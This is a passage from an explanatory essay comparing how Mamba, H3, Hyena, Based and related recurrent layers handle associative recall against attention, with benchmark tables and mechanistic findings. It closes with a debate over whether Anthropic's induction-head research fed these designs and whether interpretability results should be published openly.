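- On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the two models with 2.8 billion parameters were about equal when the passage was short. Mamba got worse as passages grew longer and Pythia did not.

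Lower perplexity therefore came with much worse recall. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, and the result with shuffled words fits that explanation. But they also point out that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the text. These models seem to lack a way of learning to use their memory for text they may be asked about later.

### Memory against recall

In their 2024 paper, Simran Arora and colleagues tested whether a larger state improves recall in practice. They trained attention, sliding-window attention, Mamba, H3 and Hyena at many sizes on MQAR. (In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a limited number of the most recent tokens.) The training sequences had 256 tokens and up to 64 pairs, and the test sequences had 1,024 tokens and up to 256 pairs. Within each type of layer, a larger state almost always gave better recall. But with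 the same amount of memory, recall varied widely between types. Mamba did best among the existing designs, and H3 and Hyena did much worse.

The researchers then designed a layer whose memory can be set to any size. Based, as they called it, is a form of linear attention with

$$\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k) = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2},$$

the first three terms of the series for the exponential in ordinary attention. If queries and keys have 16 numbers, $\phi$ produces 153 different features, so the memory grows without a matching increase in parameters. Linear attention is bad at precise comparisons between neighbouring tokens, so Based adds sliding-window attention over 64 tokens and short convolutions.

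All the models in the table were trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. SWDE and FDA test how well a model extracts facts from web pages and official documents, respectively. "Common sense" is an average score over tasks with short prompts.

| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity, recall tokens | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 7.26 | 1.74 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
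| Based, 1.3 billion | 7.43 | 1.87 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 46.7 |
| Mamba, 1.3 billion | 7.48 | 1.96 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 46.8 |
| Transformer, 360 million | 8.39 | 1.87 | 37.6 | 58.0 | 27.2 | 44.1 |
| Mamba, 358 million | 8.64 | 2.21 | 25.6 | 6.5 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| H3, 362 million | 10.60 | 4.88 | 17.6 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 39.4 |

H3 was designed for recall, but it extracted almost nothing from the FDA documents. Selection let Mamba close most of H3's perplexity gap with the transformer, but at the larger size Mamba still scored only about a sixth as high as the transformer on the same documents. Mamba looks nearly as good as the transformer if judged only by perplexity or common-sense questions. Even perplexity on recall tokens shows little of this difference, presumably because most of those tokens repeat something from a few lines earlier.

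Based did better than Mamba on all three extraction and reading tasks, by 6.2 points on average, while generating text at about the same speed. It was still 49 points behind the transformer on FDA. FDA scores vary a lot between similar models. Removing one component from a smaller Based model left its perplexity at 8.65 but lowered its FDA score from 11.7 to 1.7. Small differences on this test therefore mean little, but the gap between attention models and all the others is much too large to be noise.

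### Whether the layers use induction

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a layer recalls the way an induction circuit does. Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested this by changing internal vectors in small trained models. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", for example, the correct answer is 3. The researchers replace the first C with another token, so the model can no longer answer. Then they restore the original internal vector at a single token position, between the first and second layers, and check whether the model answers correctly again.

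The position where restoring the vector is enough shows where the model had put the information. In an induction circuit, the first layer attaches the key to the value that follows it, so restoring the vector at 3 should be enough. If restoring the vector at the final C is enough, the first layer must already have found the answer by itself, which the researchers call direct retrieval. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with vectors of 256 numbers.

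| Layer | Intact sequence | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based used the two-layer mechanism. Mamba and Hyena found the answer within the first layer, as did DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that replaces a key's old value when the key reappears. For Hyena, this fits the earlier observation that one layer can solve the easy version of recall. H3 did not learn the task, so there was no mechanism to identify.

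The researchers then varied the width of Mamba's short convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba could learn the task with a width of two or more, but failed with a width of one or no convolution. This is what we would expect if the convolution acts as the previous-token head, since two is the smallest width that includes the previous token.

Mamba used the convolution somewhat differently than expected. In nine of the ten models that had learned anything, it carried information about the key past the value, to the next key in the sequence. In "C 3 F", that means the vector at F holds both C and 3. The state space model then stores the pair and retrieves it later. Aryaman Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, since it first associates the key with its value and then looks the pair up. That is fair if "induction" means these two steps, but the circuit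 is different from Anthropic's, and anyone looking for Anthropic's circuit at the value tokens would have missed it.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a similar minimal circuit. The convolution copies and shifts the tokens so that each vector contains both the current token and the previous one. The layer's last projection then picks out the half that holds the value.

The older tests may make the convolution look more important than it is, because each value always comes directly after its key. Aryaman Arora and colleagues therefore wrote another test, Associative Treecall, in which an artificial grammar determines which tokens belong together and the distance between them varies. They compare it to reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then saying who ate the chicken. Mamba did best of all the layers. Without its convolution it still reached 93.4%, more than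 the complete Based, and it now used the two-layer route, like attention. So Mamba can learn the transformer's method but does not use it when a shortcut is available. This makes it less surprising that Mamba-3 could drop the convolution without worsening perplexity.

All of this concerns two-layer models trained on artificial data. For language models trained on real text, the best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They describe a "gather" head, which summarises a segment of the prompt, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, in the vector of a single token. A later "aggregate" head retrieves the relevant summary. They found both steps in transformers and in state-space models, though the patterns were less sharp in the state-space models. Here too, an earlier layer stores information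 and a later layer retrieves it, but the information covers a whole segment rather than a single token.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs more context than a transformer before induction appears. The paper measures induction by how similar Mamba's states are at matching points of a repeated text. Similar states show that the model has recognised the repetition, but not that it can continue it.

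### When training is the obstacle

Researchers now dispute how much the short convolution matters, because a layer that fails without it may only have needed different training. Boesch and Wee (2026) tried to settle this in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* by changing one component at a time while holding the memory at 1,024 numbers. The work is a preprint, and its models are tiny, with about 29,000 parameters in the main comparison.

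One of the layers they compared was Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory by

$$S_i = \alpha_i\, S_{i-1}\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top) + \beta_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ fades the whole memory, as in Mamba-2. The new term, the one with $k_i k_i^\top$, erases whatever the memory held under $k_i$ before the new value is written, if $k_i$ has length 1 and $\beta_i = 1$. It does this without changing values stored under unrelated keys. Neither H3 nor Mamba can erase a single value this way.

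On sequences with 32 pairs, the short convolution made more difference than this improved update:

| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, standard learning rate | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet, best learning rate | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| Mamba-2, standard learning rate | 15.1% | 59.2% |

Tuning the learning rate recovered most of what Gated DeltaNet had lost without its convolution, so the convolution mainly made recall easier to learn. Mamba-2 without a convolution never got above 17.2% at the three learning rates tested, so it seems to have needed one for recall, at least with a single layer of this size.

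In a separate experiment that bears on the memory argument, the model saw only four pairs, then irrelevant tokens, then a question. Layers that could store 32 pairs scored no better than chance, even on sequences of 64 tokens, while a two-layer attention model was perfect. Four pairs are easy to store, so capacity was not the problem. Boesch and Wee then trained an unchanged model with the question close to the pairs at first and gradually moved it further away. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 100%. Seven of ten runs succeeded this way, compared with one of ten when the model trained on the full distance from the start. Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule, and at 512 tokens the model learned reliably only when the distance increased as its accuracy improved.

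*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) also finds that the size of the state does not fully explain Mamba's failures. When the question comes before the text, the model has little to store, but the paper reports that Mamba can still fail to pick out the relevant information. Jelassi and colleagues had seen Mamba do this perfectly, but only after training it on that task.

These results are a reason for caution about treating a failed recall test as proof of what a layer cannot do. The counting argument sets a real limit, but that limit matters only with far more information than most of these tests contain. Below it, recall depends largely on whether training taught the model to keep details that are not needed immediately. Training on web text may do this poorly, because a repeated token often appears soon after its earlier occurrence.

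### Keeping some attention

The designers of H3 had already added two attention layers for better perplexity. *Zoology* helped to explain why so little attention was enough. Its authors took a model built from BaseConv, put attention into three layers, and varied which tokens could use it. The perplexities on the Pile were:

| Model | About 165 million parameters | About 360 million |
|---|---|---|
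| BaseConv only | 12.90 | 11.01 |
| Attention for random tokens | 12.13 | 12.94 |
| Attention for tokens that occurred earlier | 11.06 | 9.54 |
| Attention for tokens chosen by a learned rule | 11.06 | 9.59 |
| Attention for all tokens | 9.57 | 8.59 |
| Transformer | 11.01 | 9.44 |

(The transformer in the left column had 125 million parameters.)

With attention only for tokens that had occurred earlier in the text, the smaller model closed 1.84 points of the 1.89-point gap between BaseConv and the transformer, which is the 97.4% in the paper's abstract. The larger model closed 94%. Giving attention to random tokens helped the smaller model much less and made the larger one worse. The learned rule is more useful in practice because it applied attention to just 256 positions, avoiding quadratic computation.

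This is a better test of the link between recall and perplexity than the correlations in the Hyena paper, because the researchers changed only one thing in the model. But in the smaller model, about half of the reduction in loss came from tokens outside the 6.4% that they had defined as recall. Perhaps the definition misses many cases of recall, such as those involving common pairs or similar words, or perhaps attention at those positions does something else useful.

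With attention for all tokens in three of its layers, the larger hybrid beat the transformer by 0.85 perplexity points and needed 18% less computation. As in the H3 paper, a few layers of full attention worked better than attention in every layer. Sliding-window attention, which takes less computation than full attention, could also help. At the smaller size, Hyena with a 256-token window reached a perplexity of 10.65, lower than the transformer's 11.01, though it was still worse than the transformer on recall tokens.

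*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical construction that divides a recall task between the two kinds of layer. A Mamba layer reads a number scattered through the text, using a step size of zero for every irrelevant token, and attention layers use the result to find the token the model has to recall.

Developers of large language models adopted the same combination. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. According to Somvanshi and colleagues, its developers reported about three times the throughput of Mixtral, a transformer from Mistral AI, with a context of 8,000 tokens on one A100. Some later models use a larger share of attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have one attention layer for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet or a refinement of it. These recurrent layers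 descend from linear attention and Mamba, and none of the three hybrid models contains H3's or Hyena's long convolutions.

Hyena's successors have been most prominent in biology. Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, handles sequences of up to a million bases. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, uses Hyena layers with short, medium and long filters, along with some attention.

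### What made long contexts affordable

Jamba-1.5, the successor to Jamba, allows a rough comparison between hybrid layers and forms of attention that use less memory. According to Somvanshi and colleagues, its key-value cache takes 9 GB for a context of 256,000 tokens, whereas a 70-billion-parameter transformer needs 80 GB. The cache formula gives exactly 80 GB for Llama-3-70B if the context is counted as 262,144 tokens and a gigabyte as $2^{30}$ bytes.

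That figure already includes the saving from shared key-value heads. With a separate one for each of the 64 query heads, the cache would be eight times as large:

| Design | Cache at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter transformer, no sharing | 640 GB |
| The same with shared key-value heads | 80 GB |
| Jamba-1.5, shared heads and attention in one layer of eight | 9 GB |

Sharing heads saved a factor of eight, and replacing most of the attention layers saved a factor of about nine. Developers who want long contexts can use either method or both. Faster software for exact attention, such as FlashAttention, also made long texts more practical. FlashAttention still computes every attention score, but it avoids storing the full table of scores.

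It is hard to judge the balance between attention and subquadratic layers in the most widely used models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their architectures. Among the open models, Llama reached 128,000 tokens with attention in every layer, so subquadratic layers were not necessary for contexts of that length. They do considerably reduce the computation a long context requires, and the reduction grows with the length of the text. But Jamba, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear all kept attention layers that can look up any earlier token, an ability H3 and Hyena were meant to provide without attention.

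## How much the designs owe to the circuit analyses

Anthropic's researchers studied induction heads as part of their safety work, and other researchers then cited that work while building H3, Hyena and Mamba. Some AI safety researchers see this as a capabilities externality, in which safety research unintentionally makes AI more powerful. They have used it to argue against publishing interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally.

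The argument needs three premises. The designers must have used Anthropic's work, that work must have changed their designs, and those designs must have changed the leading models. All three must hold for the same design, because a layer heavily influenced by induction heads does little for AI progress if hardly anyone uses it.

### What the designers acknowledged

In the H3 paper's appendix on related work, Fu and colleagues cite Anthropic's work by Elhage and colleagues. They suggest that understanding the mechanisms inside large models may lead to better design choices, and say that such work informed both H3 and its tests. They also name linear attention and older recurrent networks as inspiration. In the acknowledgements, they thank Albert Gu for discussing the architecture but do not mention Anthropic.

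In the Hyena paper, Poli and colleagues describe their tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The acknowledgements in the April 2023 version thank only colleagues, computing providers and funders. A stronger statement that circulated in the debate, that Hyena "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, comes from Poli and colleagues' March 2023 blog post announcing Hyena. The full sentence lists long-sequence models such as S4, RWKV and H3, then methods for generating long convolution filters, and finally "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The circulated version replaced everything before the last item with an ellipsis, so it gave interpretability more of the credit than Poli and colleagues did.

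A second copy of the post, on another Stanford group's blog, has a reference list that shows which three interpretability papers Poli and colleagues meant. Only one, by Olsson and colleagues, is about induction heads. The other two study grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues wrote one of the grokking papers, and Nanda also co-wrote both of Anthropic's papers on induction heads. He and Chan later became prominent in the debate about capabilities externalities, so they were partly judging the effects of their own research.

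Gu and Dao cite Olsson and colleagues for the induction task, one of the two artificial tasks they use to motivate selection in Mamba.

All three groups therefore used Anthropic's work, at least as motivation, but their statements are poor evidence of how much it mattered. Researchers may cite a paper because it gave them an idea or because it helps justify one they already had, and the citation looks the same either way. In these statements, none of the groups names a design decision that would have been different without Anthropic's work.

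### What the designers could have found elsewhere

Hazy Research, the Stanford lab that built H3 and collaborated on Hyena, began working on longer sequences some months before Anthropic published its first paper on induction heads in December 2021. The lab wrote in March 2023 that it had been doing this work for two years (Hazy Research, 2023).

Most of H3 follows from linear attention. In *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, a blog post from June 2023, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) reached much the same structure from control theory. They start with a state that fades at a constant rate $\lambda$, while the coefficients for writing to it and reading from it change over time:

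$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + b_t u_t, \qquad y_t = c_t x_t + d\,u_t.$$

With a starting state of zero, this gives

$$y_t = c_t \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \lambda^{t-1-s}\, b_s u_s + d\,u_t.$$

If the layer computes $b$ and $c$ from its input, then $b$ acts as a gate before a convolution whose filter consists of the powers of $\lambda$, and $c$ acts as a gate after the convolution. This is the core of H3 and of an order-2 Hyena layer. Poli and colleagues published this derivation after building both layers, so it shows that the design can be derived without induction heads, but it doesn't show that they derived it that way.

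Hyena's other features also have sources outside interpretability. Poli and colleagues drew on butterfly decompositions, which factor a large matrix into sparse matrices that a computer can apply quickly, to allow any number of gates and filters. They took the idea of generating a filter with a small network from earlier convolution layers and from networks that represent a signal as a function of position.

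Selection had precedents too. Gu and Dao write that earlier work, including a 2020 paper of their own, had let the step size vary over time in recurrent SSMs. They say S4 and its successors kept a fixed update for computational efficiency. They name S5 and two recurrent networks from 2016 and 2017 as the most similar to their layer. If they are right, the main obstacle to Mamba was finding a fast enough algorithm, and research on induction heads did not help with that.

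| Part of the design | Source the designers name | Connection with induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| H3: queries, keys, values and gates | Linear attention | None |
| H3: diagonal SSM | S4D | None |
| H3: shift SSM | The induction and recall tests | Gives access to the previous token |
| Hyena: short convolutions | RWKV | Give access to the previous token |
| Hyena: any number of gates and filters | Butterfly decompositions | None |
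| Hyena: network-generated filters | Earlier convolution layers | Refined on recall tests |
| Mamba: variable step size | Gates in recurrent networks | Motivated partly by the induction task |

### The previous token

The best evidence that Anthropic's work changed a design is the shift SSM in H3. Nothing in linear attention suggests shifting the keys by one place. Fu and colleagues explain the shift by the needs of their tests, where the shift SSM can detect an event, such as the marker in the induction task, and the diagonal SSM can then remember the token that follows. They chose the induction task because of Olsson and colleagues' paper, and the older SSMs did worse on it than on associative recall. H3 would quite plausibly have lacked the shift SSM without Anthropic's work.

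The case is weaker for Hyena's short convolutions. Poli and colleagues present them as a generalisation of a step in RWKV, which mixes each token's vector $u_t$ with the one before it:

$$k_t = W_k\big(\mu\,u_t + (1-\mu)\,u_{t-1}\big) = \mu\,W_k u_t + (1-\mu)\,W_k u_{t-1}.$$

If $\mu$ is a single number between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the current key and the previous one. This is the same formula as for smeared keys, which Olsson and colleagues used to get one-layer transformers to do induction. Poli and colleagues point out the resemblance and call the induction heads paper influential, but they describe smeared keys as "a similar idea", not as the source of theirs. They cite a version of RWKV's code from 2021, a year before the smeared-key experiment. The citation alone does not establish that this version already mixed neighbouring tokens, but if it did, RWKV's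 developer had found the idea independently.

Older recall tests might also have led to the shift SSM, because associative recall requires a layer to connect neighbouring tokens too. But Ba and colleagues had presented it as a toy task, whereas Anthropic gave a reason to think this kind of recall matters in real language models. SSM researchers had many tests to choose from, and S4 was already far ahead of transformers on the popular Long Range Arena. The designers most likely learned from the circuit analyses which weakness to look for.

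### Dividing the credit

Chan thinks interpretability deserves little of the credit. He noted that studying models on toy tasks was not new, and that in the Mamba paper Gu and Dao used neither Olsson and colleagues' way of measuring induction heads nor their repeated random tokens. He expressed his doubt in terms of the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have arrived.

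For example, suppose that H3 required linear attention and a reason to focus on recall, and that either the circuit analyses or the older recall tests could have supplied that reason. These three contributions can be added in six orders, and each gets credit for the share of orders in which it supplies the last thing H3 needed. Linear attention does so in four orders, and the other two do so in one each. The circuit analyses then get one sixth of the credit, although the designers could have built H3 without them. If the older tests would not have been persuasive by themselves, the circuit analyses become necessary and their share rises to one half. Their share therefore depends largely on whether Fu and colleagues would have taken associative recall seriously without Anthropic's papers, which no published evidence settles.

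Chan's observation about the tests is accurate for Mamba. It matters less for H3, because designers can learn from a circuit without copying the experiments that revealed it. Fu and colleagues did this when they adapted the induction circuit to sketch how attention can solve associative recall.

Christopher Potts (2025) gives interpretability more credit in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay he wrote for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He answers the complaint that interpretability has not improved AI models, and one of his counterexamples is that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models (e.g., BASED, H3)". He doesn't argue for this example in detail, but there is a good case for it. H3's designers said that research on mechanisms had informed their layer. Based followed from research on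 how well language models recall. The test behind that research, multi-query associative recall, is closer to Anthropic's original experiment than any of the tests in the H3 paper.

Potts also defines interpretability more broadly than Chan does in this debate. He includes informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, even when researchers combine it with intuition and trial and error. On that definition, *Zoology* was interpretability research when it traced the perplexity gap to repeated tokens, and so was much of the work that led to Hyena. The designs then owe a lot to interpretability, but not necessarily to Anthropic. Whether they owe much to Anthropic matters more for the argument about externalities, because nobody in the debate proposed to stop architecture researchers from analysing their own models.

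### Whether the designs reached leading models

Before Mamba appeared, Chan doubted that any of this had affected the best models. He said researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art systems or kept helping at larger scales. He cited Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods which benefit from more computation tend to beat systems built around human insight. By this reasoning, a layer designed around one known circuit should lose its advantage as models grow.

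Potts objects that a design informed by interpretability need not be highly specialised. Researchers studied how transformers represent word order, found that absolute position encodings were limited and replaced them with better ones, which helped make today's long contexts possible. Scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough. The short convolution seems similarly general, since it gives a layer access to neighbouring tokens without fixing how it uses them.

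Mamba changed part of Chan's view. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. He and Nanda had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he wrote that this argument now seemed substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much credit for Mamba.

Several large open models now use layers descended from linear attention and Mamba, always alongside attention. H3's and Hyena's long convolutions have not become common in language models, though Together AI built StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by grafting parts of transformers and Hyena together during training. Leading closed models may use something similar, but their architectures are secret.

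A problem for the externality argument is that H3, the design that draws most clearly on induction heads, has little direct presence in current models. Mamba has had much more influence but draws on them less. The argument could still hold indirectly, because Mamba kept H3's output gate and a short convolution descended from the shift SSM. But even the convolution is now optional, since Mamba-3 does without it. Anthropic's work has probably had only a small effect on the best models by this route, though it may not be zero.

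Hazy Research, the lab behind H3, probably did more for long contexts with FlashAttention than with H3, and FlashAttention has nothing to do with induction heads. The lab wrote that FlashAttention had shown that contexts of 32,000 tokens were possible, and that it had heard OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were using the algorithm.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Safety researchers who cited H3 as a real example of an externality expected it to have little effect on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and they doubted that its type of architecture would become the state of the art. But they worried that if a partial understanding of one circuit could already help designers, a much better understanding of models might help them a lot more. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warned that interpretability may have produced few capability gains only because it is still far behind the models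 it studies.

Some critics go further and regard the whole field as harmful on balance. They argue that a discovery about how networks function can serve either safety or capabilities, but that capabilities research is easier and has far more people working on it, so a discovery equally useful for both would mostly speed up capabilities. They advise studying narrower questions that matter mainly for safety, such as what a model values.

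This conclusion does not necessarily follow. If a problem is easy because there are many ways to solve it, one more way adds little. If safety problems are hard because no good approach exists, a single workable one could help a great deal. H3 is a fairly good example of the first case, since RWKV and the older recall tests could also have led to similar ideas.

James Payor thought Anthropic's circuit research was great but that publishing it had probably been harmful. Supporters of publication hope that such work will attract talented people to interpretability, but Payor replied that it also attracts people to projects like Hyena. He preferred to share results within trusted groups and to recruit by inviting people to workshops. Nate Soares similarly favoured a large interpretability community that would share its findings freely internally, keep them from everyone else, and not use them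 to advance capabilities.

Nanda argued for openness. He considers interpretability crucial for making AI safe and thinks that researchers are not yet good at it, so he wants a large field that includes academics from outside the safety community. Secrecy would make such a field much harder to build, and in his view that harm outweighs some capabilities externalities. He is still concerned about direct effects on capabilities, and mentioned induction heads as an example. But he thinks that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse researchers, and that choosing the right research matters more than deciding afterwards whether to publish it.

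The history of induction heads gives Nanda some support. Because Anthropic published its claims, researchers elsewhere could test them, and Yin and Steinhardt found that other heads matter more for few-shot learning in larger models. A small circle of trusted readers might have taken much longer to discover this.

However, interpretability does more good than harm only if it eventually makes AI safer. Potts, who is enthusiastic about the field, writes that it has not yet come close to doing so. He recommends that interpretability researchers produce more concrete improvements to models and diversify away from safety. From his point of view, H3 is a success the field should repeat. Someone who worries about externalities could accept every fact in his account and still consider H3 harmful.

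Marius Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a compromise, prompted in part by concerns about H3. They think researchers should weigh, case by case, how much a result would help safety against how much it would help capabilities. Results with little potential to advance capabilities should go to a wide audience, while riskier ones should at first go only to a few trusted people and organisations. They also warned that a few publications will account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has little evidence that a major one will be harmless.

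Their rule is hard to apply to the induction heads paper, even in hindsight. Most of the paper explains existing models and offers no method for building better ones. The closest it comes to one is the smeared-key experiment, which resembles what RWKV, H3 and Hyena do. Olsson and colleagues could have published the paper without that experiment, but it was one of their few tests that went beyond correlation, so the paper would have been less convincing as an explanation of in-context learning.
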